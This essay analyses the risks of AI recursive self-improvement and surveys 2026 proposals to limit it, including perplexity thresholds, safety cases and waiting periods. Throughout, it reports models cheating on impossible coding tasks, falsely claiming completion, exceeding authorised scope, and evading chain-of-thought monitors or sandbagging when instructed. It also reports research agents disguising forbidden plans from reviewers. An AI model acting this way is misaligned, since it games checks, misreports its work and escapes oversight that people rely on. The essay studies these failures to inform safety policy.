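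In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expects that the current pace of progress could continue into RSI, and OpenAI is directing its research towards RSI because he thinks there is no other way to stay at the frontier. He wants companies to slow down when they lack confidence in their safeguards, and to use AI to improve those safeguards.

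### How reliable alignment training is

Pachocki describes two main methods of alignment training and a weakness in each. In the first, a grader, usually another AI, scores the model's actions against a written set of principles during reinforcement learning. This can work very well on average, but the model has to extend the principles to situations its training didn't cover. In the July incident, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits that the same principles should have implied.

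The second method relies on what a model learns in pretraining. For example, developers might add material that encourages it to think like a well-intentioned character. But if they then train it hard on very difficult objectives, it can learn to justify whatever achieves the goal with thoughts that still sound good. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent incidents involving another company's model. This is a particular concern for RSI because each new model would presumably get a lot of training on difficult objectives.

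AI models sometimes misbehave when they can't complete a task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, cites developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. An automated research laboratory would be a very large team of AI agents, and working in teams may make misbehavior worse. Anthropic found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

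On the other hand, newer models seem to be better aligned. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and its successor, Astra, never did. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

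A model that shows no failures in testing may still have the fault. If it passes 300 out of 300 trials, for example, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that this limits the results and that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The first premise therefore holds for now, although alignment methods are improving.

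### How a fault reaches the next model

AI already writes training tasks, generates data and grades answers, and each of these can accidentally pass a fault on to the next model. If a model that slightly overrates confident answers grades its successor's training, the successor learns to sound more confident than it should, and may pass on the same bias when it grades the next model. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar problem when AI starts to invent measures of alignment as well as optimise for them, because a flaw in a measure would spread to all the research that used it.

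A human reviewer might not think to look for some of these mistakes, because a person would be unlikely to make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that builds a test for hidden scheming and saves it in a file whose name contains the word "scheming", so the model being tested can tell what the test is for.

A model could also pass on a fault deliberately, by tampering with the data or tests that shape its successor. The evidence that a model would do this is weak. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks, but testers had told it to try. The finding shows that Astra has some of the necessary ability, but not whether it would ever use it unprompted.

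Even an AI trying to pass on its own goals might fail, because it would have much the same trouble aligning its successor as its developers had aligning it. A cautious AI might therefore choose not to build a successor at all. This makes it less likely that successive AIs would all pursue the same hidden goal, but it gives people little reassurance, since a successor that ignores its predecessor's goals may also ignore human goals.

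### The arithmetic of twenty hand-offs

Small risks add up over many generations. Suppose that each hand-off from one model to the next preserves the intended goals with probability p, that the hand-offs are independent, and that nobody ever repairs a fault. The probability that the goals survive n hand-offs is:

P = p^n

If each AI has a 99% chance of passing its goals on to its successor, the goals have an 82% chance of surviving twenty hand-offs. If the chance at each hand-off is 95%, the chance of surviving all twenty falls to 36%. A developer might accept a 5% risk for a single model, but a process that repeated that risk twenty times would more likely than not go wrong.

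Nobody has measured p, and alignment is a matter of degree, so these figures only illustrate how risks compound. They also rest on doubtful assumptions, including that each hand-off succeeds or fails independently. Successive models will probably share training methods, so their hand-offs may succeed or fail together. Suppose one alignment method works either for every generation or for none, with a 95% chance that it works. Each hand-off still has a 95% chance of success, but the chance that all twenty succeed is now 95% instead of 36%.

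The simple calculation exaggerates the danger in that respect, but shared causes also make a fault harder to discover. Suppose ten safety studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and would all wrongly clear the model if it were, the chance is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues think research by AI is especially prone to shared errors, because copies of a model have the same weights and training.

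The value of p is also unlikely to stay constant. Suppose the chance of failure starts at 1% per hand-off. If it doubles after every five hand-offs, because more capable models are harder to align, the goals survive all twenty with probability 0.46. If it halves after every five, because safety research is improving, that probability is 0.91, and it stays near 0.90 however many hand-offs follow. The goals can therefore survive a long series of hand-offs if safety methods improve fast enough.

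Repair makes the biggest difference. Let f be the chance that a sound model produces a faulty successor, and s the chance that someone or something corrects an existing fault at the next hand-off. If G is the probability that the current model is sound, the probability for the next one is:

(1 − f) × G + s × (1 − G)

The table uses f = 5% and starts with a sound model.

| Chance of repair at each hand-off | Probability that the model after twenty hand-offs is sound |
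|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 91% |

The rapid improvement on OpenAI's scope test suggests that developers can repair at least some faults between one model and the next. But OpenAI first had to discover the July incident, work out what went wrong and build a test for it. Without people, an AI would have to do all this, including recognising that the behaviour was wrong even though its own training might have taught it to behave the same way.

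In the table, a line of models also counts as a success if the last one is sound, even if earlier ones were faulty. Even in the bottom row, the chance that at least one fault appears is 64%, so repair only helps if a faulty model does no lasting damage first. Repair could also become less effective. If the chance of repair is 50% for the first ten hand-offs and then falls to zero because nobody can recognise faults any more, the probability that the last model is sound is 54% instead of 91%.

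### Keeping up with the work

Whether people can still recognise faults depends partly on how much work they have to check. AI already writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can comfortably review it. Safety research is harder to check than most code, because much of it has no clear right answer.

Bowkis and colleagues contrast "crisp" tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof, with "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies. Developers can't safely give a powerful model a real opportunity to do serious harm to see whether the model would take it, so they test it in artificial situations and judge how far the results apply elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement on some fuzzy questions is systematically flawed, so reviewers may miss a wrong conclusion no matter how many times they check it.

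Training on human approval could make this worse. If reviewers reward work that looks right to them, the remaining errors will tend to be ones they don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues argue this without measuring it, and they accept that human research contains undetected errors too. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

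People can check a model by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that this can catch far more misbehaviour than watching a model's actions and answers alone. Another AI can do the reading, which helps with the volume of work. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that the method might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their choices would affect it.

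OpenAI's system card for Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol had over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

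Pachocki gives three reasons why he can rely less on this kind of monitoring. First, OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, because a model under such pressure might learn to hide its thoughts. But models now reason while they talk to people, use tools and work with other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

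Design choices could make AI even harder to monitor. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

These findings don't show that Astra is secretly misbehaving. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, and the company found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text. Astra also broke fewer rules overall than its predecessor. But a less readable model's good record is harder to trust, because the drop in flags could partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

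Pachocki hopes to make up some of the loss by training monitors that have direct access to a model's internal activity. He still expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. A company that keeps people in the process would then have a reason to slow down, but a fully autonomous process would continue unless somebody had built in a rule to stop it.

### Correcting or stopping a later model

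A fault in an AI is much more dangerous if people can't correct it. A more capable model might be harder to correct because it is better at hiding a fault, or because its company has come to depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki doubt that an off switch would be enough, since a system may run in many places and people have to notice a problem before they can respond. They add that AI could cause such difficulties without outperforming people at everything, if it is widespread enough or makes important decisions.

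In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) imagines three possible results if RSI takes off. The AI might be a far stronger version of today's, still working mostly through computers. It might act independently in the physical world but reason in terms people understand. Or it might think about the world in ways people can't follow. In the third case, he suggests, asking people for guidance would be like asking a dog which country its family should move to. He doesn't know which result is most likely, and doubts anybody has thought about the question enough.

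There is less evidence for this premise than for the others. AI can become more capable without becoming more resistant to correction. Astra, for example, is more capable than its predecessor and better at staying within its authorised scope. Developers' methods of control may improve too. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even if AI's capabilities grow faster than people's means of controlling them, that doesn't prove control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they currently need to be.

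"Irreversible" is also a high standard. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. The July incident fell far short of that. A company could recover from losing control of a model for a week, even if serious harm resulted.

But the conclusion is only that there is a risk, so it doesn't require every later model to be uncontrollable. Currently, it is mostly people who fix AI's faults, and removing people means relying on AI to notice and correct faults that it may share. That is a good reason to be cautious even if the probability of disaster is small, though the four premises can't show how small it is.

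### Letting AI do the safety research

The best reply to this argument is that AI may improve safety research as much as it improves everything else. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope RSI will produce a breakthrough in alignment. Pachocki notes that past progress on alignment often came from general progress in AI. For example, reasoning models made it possible to monitor a chain of thought.

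Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents and weak supervisors was encouraging. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, measured progress by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, although the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

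In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce a wider range of failures. The ten kinds included deception, flattery, made-up claims, leaks of private information and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each kind, the agents worked on a small open model with roughly two to seven billion weights.

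Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of the literature, choose a method and write a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. Other AIs checked that its code matched the paper and broke no rules. The agent then had about half an hour on one chip to train the small model, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or see the test questions.

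On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such shares, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

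Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They generally also worked in Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also beat the human researchers, but the conditions were unequal, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat the results as a direct comparison. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method, but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. Human proposals for reducing deception closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for the agents, though the best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result.

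More surprisingly, starting from a human researcher's idea didn't help the agents. They seem to need little advice on method once someone has chosen the problem and built the tests.

A monitor also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the monitor relied partly on the agents' visible reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their intentions as readily. People would therefore have to remain able to monitor any automated safety researcher.

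### Can a model align one more capable than itself?

In most of the study, a strong model improved much weaker ones, while RSI would need the reverse. So Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

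This is evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, but the two were close in capability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scoring 158. The early version of Opus had also already received some alignment training. Petri was an independent check in the main experiments, but here it supplied the score that Sonnet was trying to raise, so the result may overstate how well the winning method works.

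The more important limit is that people had already identified the ten failures and found ways to measure them. Developers worry most about faults in a successor that nobody has seen before, or that are too rare to appear in tests. The study can't show whether Sonnet would find such a fault, and without knowing what to look for, its agents would have had no score to improve. The three researchers later narrowed the study's title, first published as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by dropping "reliably" and adding "well-characterized".

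They also didn't test whether the improvements survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. That is a serious omission, because Pachocki describes this kind of training as a threat to good behaviour learned earlier.

Supporters of automated alignment hope to get around the difference in ability by taking small steps. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, one generation of AI models helps people align the next and estimate the chance that it is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, the new generation joins the research and helps assess its own successor. If the researchers realise that they can't find a way to align the next model, they can stop. The plan fails badly if they wrongly believe they have succeeded, because an unsafe model then helps assess the one after it.

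Conitzer objects that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that will do the research is itself alignment work. It would be the last alignment work people did, and if they got it wrong, nobody outside the process would be there to correct it. He thinks some automated alignment is better than none if RSI goes ahead anyway, but he considers relying on it a desperate gamble.

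His objection doesn't apply to partial automation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose a division of work in which people choose or build the tests, AI searches for promising methods, and people refine the best ones. Their results suggest that this could make known faults rarer and easier to repair, which would mean a lower f and a higher s in the arithmetic of hand-offs. It helps much less with faults that nobody has learned to measure.

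Automated safety research could also work but fall behind capabilities research. The agents in the study could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect some serious failures to appear only when a model works for days at a time, so alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about deception or loss of control, but he considers today's models an almost endless source of evidence about how alignment goes wrong.

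## What would have to be shown before full autonomy is allowed?

Several prominent calls for companies to hold back fully autonomous RSI, or the superintelligence it might produce, apply only until certain conditions are met. These conditions differ in what they require and in who would decide that they have been met, and nobody yet knows how to meet some of them.

### What the texts ask for

The earliest proposal sets no conditions for lifting its restriction. In March 2024, Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing as part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed on several red lines, one of which rules out AI that copies or improves itself unless people have explicitly approved this and help to do it. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Because it requires human assistance, this red line rules out full autonomy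 however safe the process becomes, but it still allows a dangerous successor if somebody has approved it and helped to build it.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Signatories ranged from Bengio to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Because the prohibition would cover only superintelligence, it would permit fully autonomous RSI that stayed well short of that level, though it may be impossible to be sure in advance that it would.

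Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote to countries and AI developers on 14 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*). According to Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, Türk asked countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have done the work to make it safe. Brakel is policy director at the Future of Life Institute, so the "until" may be his wording and not Türk's.

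A week later OpenAI published its own condition. It wrote that fully autonomous RSI isn't happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", a passage quoted in BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The decision would also depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI's post, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways for people to stay in the self-improvement loop. OpenAI is therefore working towards most of the automation but holding back from full autonomy.

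On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, a group of civil society organisations asked governments to "limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely" in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). Four days later, the statement had 22 organisations and nine individuals as signatories, among them the AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Their condition sounds almost the same as OpenAI's, but they object that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to turn those limits into one common threshold that independent bodies verify.

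The two texts also restrict different things. OpenAI's condition applies only to *fully autonomous* RSI, while the civil society statement applies to RSI in general. This matters because, on the broadest definitions of RSI, the civil society condition would restrict work that every frontier company does today. Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'* reports that companies still disagree about what counts as RSI. "Limit" is also vague, since it could mean anything from a cap on computing power to a halt. Other campaigners have gone further, as the title of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* indicates, and they target frontier AI as a whole.

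### Pachocki's first limit

None of these texts gives a measurement that would show when a company should stop. Pachocki suggested one on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Developers would then agree on the next limit. They would also need shared norms for evaluating models near the limit, and for looking for holes in their safety cases, before anyone first used the models.

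Pachocki's sense of urgency comes from results in mathematics. For more than a year, OpenAI had tested its models on unsolved problems. When it upgraded to a model that was moderately better at predicting text, answers to questions staff had thought about for years began appearing one after another in a Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, because people in that field have often missed simple insights for years. AI should help with alignment and monitoring too, but he doubts it will help fast enough to keep pace.

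Pachocki thinks developers should obviously avoid full RSI without human oversight. But he thinks the usual question, how many human researchers AI has replaced, overlooks AI discovering better ways to pretrain models, which may be the most important change. He therefore bases his limit on how capable a model is, regardless of how much AI helped to build it. The limit would stop even a laboratory staffed entirely by people, but it would let a fully autonomous process run freely until it reached the same capability. This is incomplete as a condition on autonomy because somebody would still have to decide when people may leave the process.

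### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The score depends only on the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came. If those were p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

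perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a log-perplexity of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

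OpenAI published these log-perplexities for its models. The perplexities and probabilities in the table follow from them if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. "Typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Converse fluently |
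| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Reason usefully in a chain of thought |
| Model behind the mathematics results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% | Unknown |

The differences in prediction score look small beside the differences in ability. Pachocki attributes this to new abilities emerging as prediction improves, and he stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which score. He expects more transformative abilities in the next window, but he doesn't know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

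### Does perplexity track dangerous ability?

Perplexity has two advantages as a tripwire. Developers can measure it during pretraining, before they teach the model to use tools or test what it can do, so a company could stop a run when it reaches the limit. It also saturates more slowly than a benchmark does. Pachocki points out that the tests people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were of little use by GPT-4, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout.

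The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that it covers only pretraining. As Pachocki admits, chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity at all. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi read the data points off OpenAI's graph and found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score, it would have allowed nearly three years of progress, including the whole shift to reasoning models. A binding limit would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, because perplexity wouldn't measure the gains.

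Log-perplexity is an average over all tokens, so it can hide improvement on the ones that matter. Suppose one token in a thousand requires real insight, such as the key step in a proof, and a new model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1% to 50%. Log-perplexity falls by only 0.004. If the model instead goes from 80% to 90% on half of all tokens, predictable ones such as closing brackets, log-perplexity falls by 0.059, about fifteen times as much. The first change could be far more dangerous. Log-perplexity has been informative so far because abilities tend to improve together in practice, but it doesn't show which abilities improved.

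Nobody knows how low the score can go either, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 closes 38% of the remaining gap if the lowest possible score is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller gains near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, equally spaced limits would permit increasingly large jumps in ability.

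Log-perplexity is hard to compare between companies because their models may split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "sunlight" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another splits it into "sun" and "light" and gives each part 1/2. Both models give the whole word the same probability, but the first has a log-perplexity of 1.39 and the second 0.69. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring bits per byte instead, which divides by the length of the text, so both models would score 0.25 on "sunlight".

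Different companies also test on different text. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't normally see. Microsoft could compare its model directly because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called that access a special case. Thezvi argues that companies should publish their figures anyway, since the trend within one company's models is useful even if it can't be compared with another's.

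Because of these weaknesses, a perplexity limit would work better as a trigger for scrutiny than as a measure of danger. Developers have reason to look for new abilities when a model falls below 0.70, but they can't conclude that it is harmless just because it stays above that limit. Pachocki wants other measurements alongside perplexity, and developers would have to rely mostly on those to assess reasoning, hacking and AI research.

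### Limits relative to people

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned his proposal into two principles. The first, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could change as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow. The second is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on monitorability.

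The principles can lead to different conclusions. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A developer could therefore prove that its safeguards work and still have to stop because the model would be too far ahead of people. In most arguments about alignment, by contrast, solving the technical problem removes the objection.

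But it is unclear how anyone would measure the distance between AI and human capabilities. The published perplexities compare models only with one another, not with people, even though Altman and Brockman call the measure their "closest approximation of model IQ". "Human capabilities" is also ambiguous. If it includes what people can do with AI assistance, every better assistant raises the limit, and AI could advance indefinitely without increasing its measured lead over people. If it means what people can do unaided, the limit would barely change.

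In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman presented the proposal as "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Many of those details are missing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists three of them: where the first limit would lie, who would verify that companies respected it, and what would happen if a company didn't.

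Monitorability is a sensible first test, since people can't correct what they can't see, and Astra was harder to monitor than OpenAI's earlier models. A good monitor gives people a chance to intervene, but this helps only if someone reads the warnings and the process stops when they object. A company that passed the test would have a reason to build a more capable model, though it would still need a separate argument for letting the model work with nobody watching.

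### Three kinds of condition

The conditions are technical (what AI does), institutional (who checks it) or democratic (who consents to it). The table sorts the six texts this way, using Brakel's summary for Türk's technical condition.

| Text | Technical | Institutional | Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line, 2024 | None | People approve and assist | None |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable | None | Strong public support |
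| Türk, September 2026 | Researchers have made RSI safe | States regulate companies and verify capabilities | States build a global consensus |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | RSI is safe and people keep control | Shared standards that governments may adopt | Informed democratic choices |
| Civil society, September 2026 | RSI is safe | An independent authority verifies and enforces | None as a condition, though civil society joins the negotiations |
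| OpenAI, November 2026 | Safeguards before each threshold, starting with monitorability | Standards that developers share | Society decides how far AI may exceed people |

A process could satisfy one column and fail another. If a company solved alignment but let nobody examine its evidence, it would meet the technical condition, but nobody else could tell. Public approval wouldn't make an unsafe process safe. The technical conditions also have to come first in practice, because voters and regulators can't make an informed choice about a risk that nobody has estimated.

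### Who has to prove it, and to whom?

The condition "until it can be done safely" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The civil society signatories explicitly put it there by proposing an authority that would require developers to demonstrate that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, even when they only use those systems internally. Altman and Brockman's second principle assigns the burden the same way.

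The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is. In February 2026, Anthropic found it hard to confidently rule out that a model had reached the company's threshold for AI research. With that kind of doubt, the work can continue if critics have to prove danger, but must stop if the developer has to prove safety.

Somebody also has to decide how much proof is enough. Amodei has written that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), so "safely" must mean with a risk small enough to accept. Suppose society would accept a 1% chance of losing control over twenty generations of models. If the risks are independent and nobody repairs a fault, each hand-off can carry a risk of at most about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about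 6,000 hand-offs without a failure, but the whole process has only twenty. Testing can contribute, but most of the case for safety would have to rest on understanding why hand-offs preserve the intended goals.

Such an understanding is open to dispute, so it matters who judges it. Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment" but don't name a judge. OpenAI had said in September that its proposed international standards weren't meant as a system of licensing, compulsory testing before release or model approval, and that governments could choose whether to adopt them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Pachocki has been more open to outside judges. He suggested in his September essay that company policies might have to become mandatory standards involving outside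 auditors, governments or international bodies, Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

Without an outside judge, a company can declare its own condition met. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic, which is delaying training of its next model until it is satisfied, and which decides what "satisfied" means. In a letter quoted in FinanzNachrichten's *UN Rights Chief Calls For Tighter AI Rules To Avoid 'existential Risks'*, Türk objected more broadly that no company should settle alone "which risks the world must accept". But an outside judge wouldn't be enough on its own, because, as Business Standard notes, there is no common method for determining whether a model can safely help train its successor. The judge would have the same gap in knowledge as the company and less access to the evidence.

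### A safety case for models that don't exist yet

A safety case normally covers a particular system in a particular use. Fully autonomous RSI would produce a series of systems, and the people deciding whether to start it could not examine most of them. There seem to be three ways to address this.

A developer could write a new safety case for each successor and wait for people to accept it before the successor begins work. This is the easiest kind of safety case to defend, since the model already exists and testers can study it. But the process isn't fully autonomous, because it stops until somebody approves each successor.

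Alternatively, the developer could write one safety case for the whole process. It would have to show that the first model is safe and that any safe model in the series will produce a safe successor. If both claims are true, every later model is safe too. This is reasoning by induction, and a Gödel machine relies on something like it when it requires a proof before each rewrite. For today's models, the second claim is the problem because it covers models far more capable than any that exist, while the best direct evidence is Anthropic's experiment in which Sonnet 5 improved the alignment of a model only slightly more capable than itself. A safety case could replace "any safe model" with "any model that passes these tests", but then the tests would have to remain valid for models able to recognise and defeat them.

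The third option is a safety case that expires. A developer might argue that the process is safe for three generations, or until log-perplexity reaches 0.70, after which it must stop and people must review the evidence. AI could work alone between reviews, much as AutoResearch does overnight. This would fit Pachocki's successive limits and seems the most realistic of the three options, provided that the process reliably stops. But because people would still be needed at every review, it would allow long stretches of autonomy, not full autonomy.

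Only the safety case for the whole process would justify removing people permanently, and developers are furthest from being able to write that one. With the other two, a company could get much of the benefit of automation while keeping occasional human reviews. The argument for insisting on full autonomy therefore has to rest on the drawbacks of those reviews.

### When a condition amounts to a ban

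A condition that nobody can meet has the same effect as a ban. "Safely" would be such a condition if it meant zero risk. "Broad scientific consensus" would be another if it required 90% of researchers to agree and 15% opposed superintelligence whatever the evidence.

A condition that nobody can meet *yet* stops the process for now but gives researchers something to work towards, and a developer who disagrees can try to produce the evidence. People who say "until" could find out which kind of condition they support by describing a result that would change their minds. Anyone who can't think of one wants a ban, which is a coherent position with its own arguments, and should defend it as a ban. The Beijing red line is closer to a ban, since no amount of evidence would remove its requirement for human approval. Altman and Brockman would "rather never build" superintelligence than build it in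 a way that surrenders human control.

Vague conditions can also be too easy to meet. If nobody has defined "sufficient safeguards" in advance, a company under commercial pressure can decide that whatever it has is sufficient. Anthropic said in June that a pause would need rules about what triggers it, what lifts it and who oversees it (Babu, 2026, *What happens when AI no longer needs us to improve*). Pachocki asks for a standard that would determine what triggers a pause and what lifts it, but PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that he set no first limit or date.

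"Until" also suggests that people will settle the question once. Altman describes limits that can increase as confidence in safety grows, but he doesn't mention lowering them if confidence falls. OpenAI can monitor Astra less well than it could monitor its earlier models, so permission based on how readable those models were would now be out of date. Any permission for full autonomy would need a rule for withdrawing it, and people would have to remain able to take the work back.

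## How would a limit on self-improvement work?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out the most detailed proposal so far for a legal limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI). The essay, from 30 November, outlines five principles for American legislation, which would cover only companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
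2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models and can block training, internal use or release.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. A company waits for a fixed period before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks any model that passes one without matching safety and security.

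Only the waiting period is specific to RSI, but it depends on the others more than its name, a "speed limit", suggests.

### The waiting period

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI that writes code for filtering data to full autonomy, and wants a rule that draws a line in between. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. He compares it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

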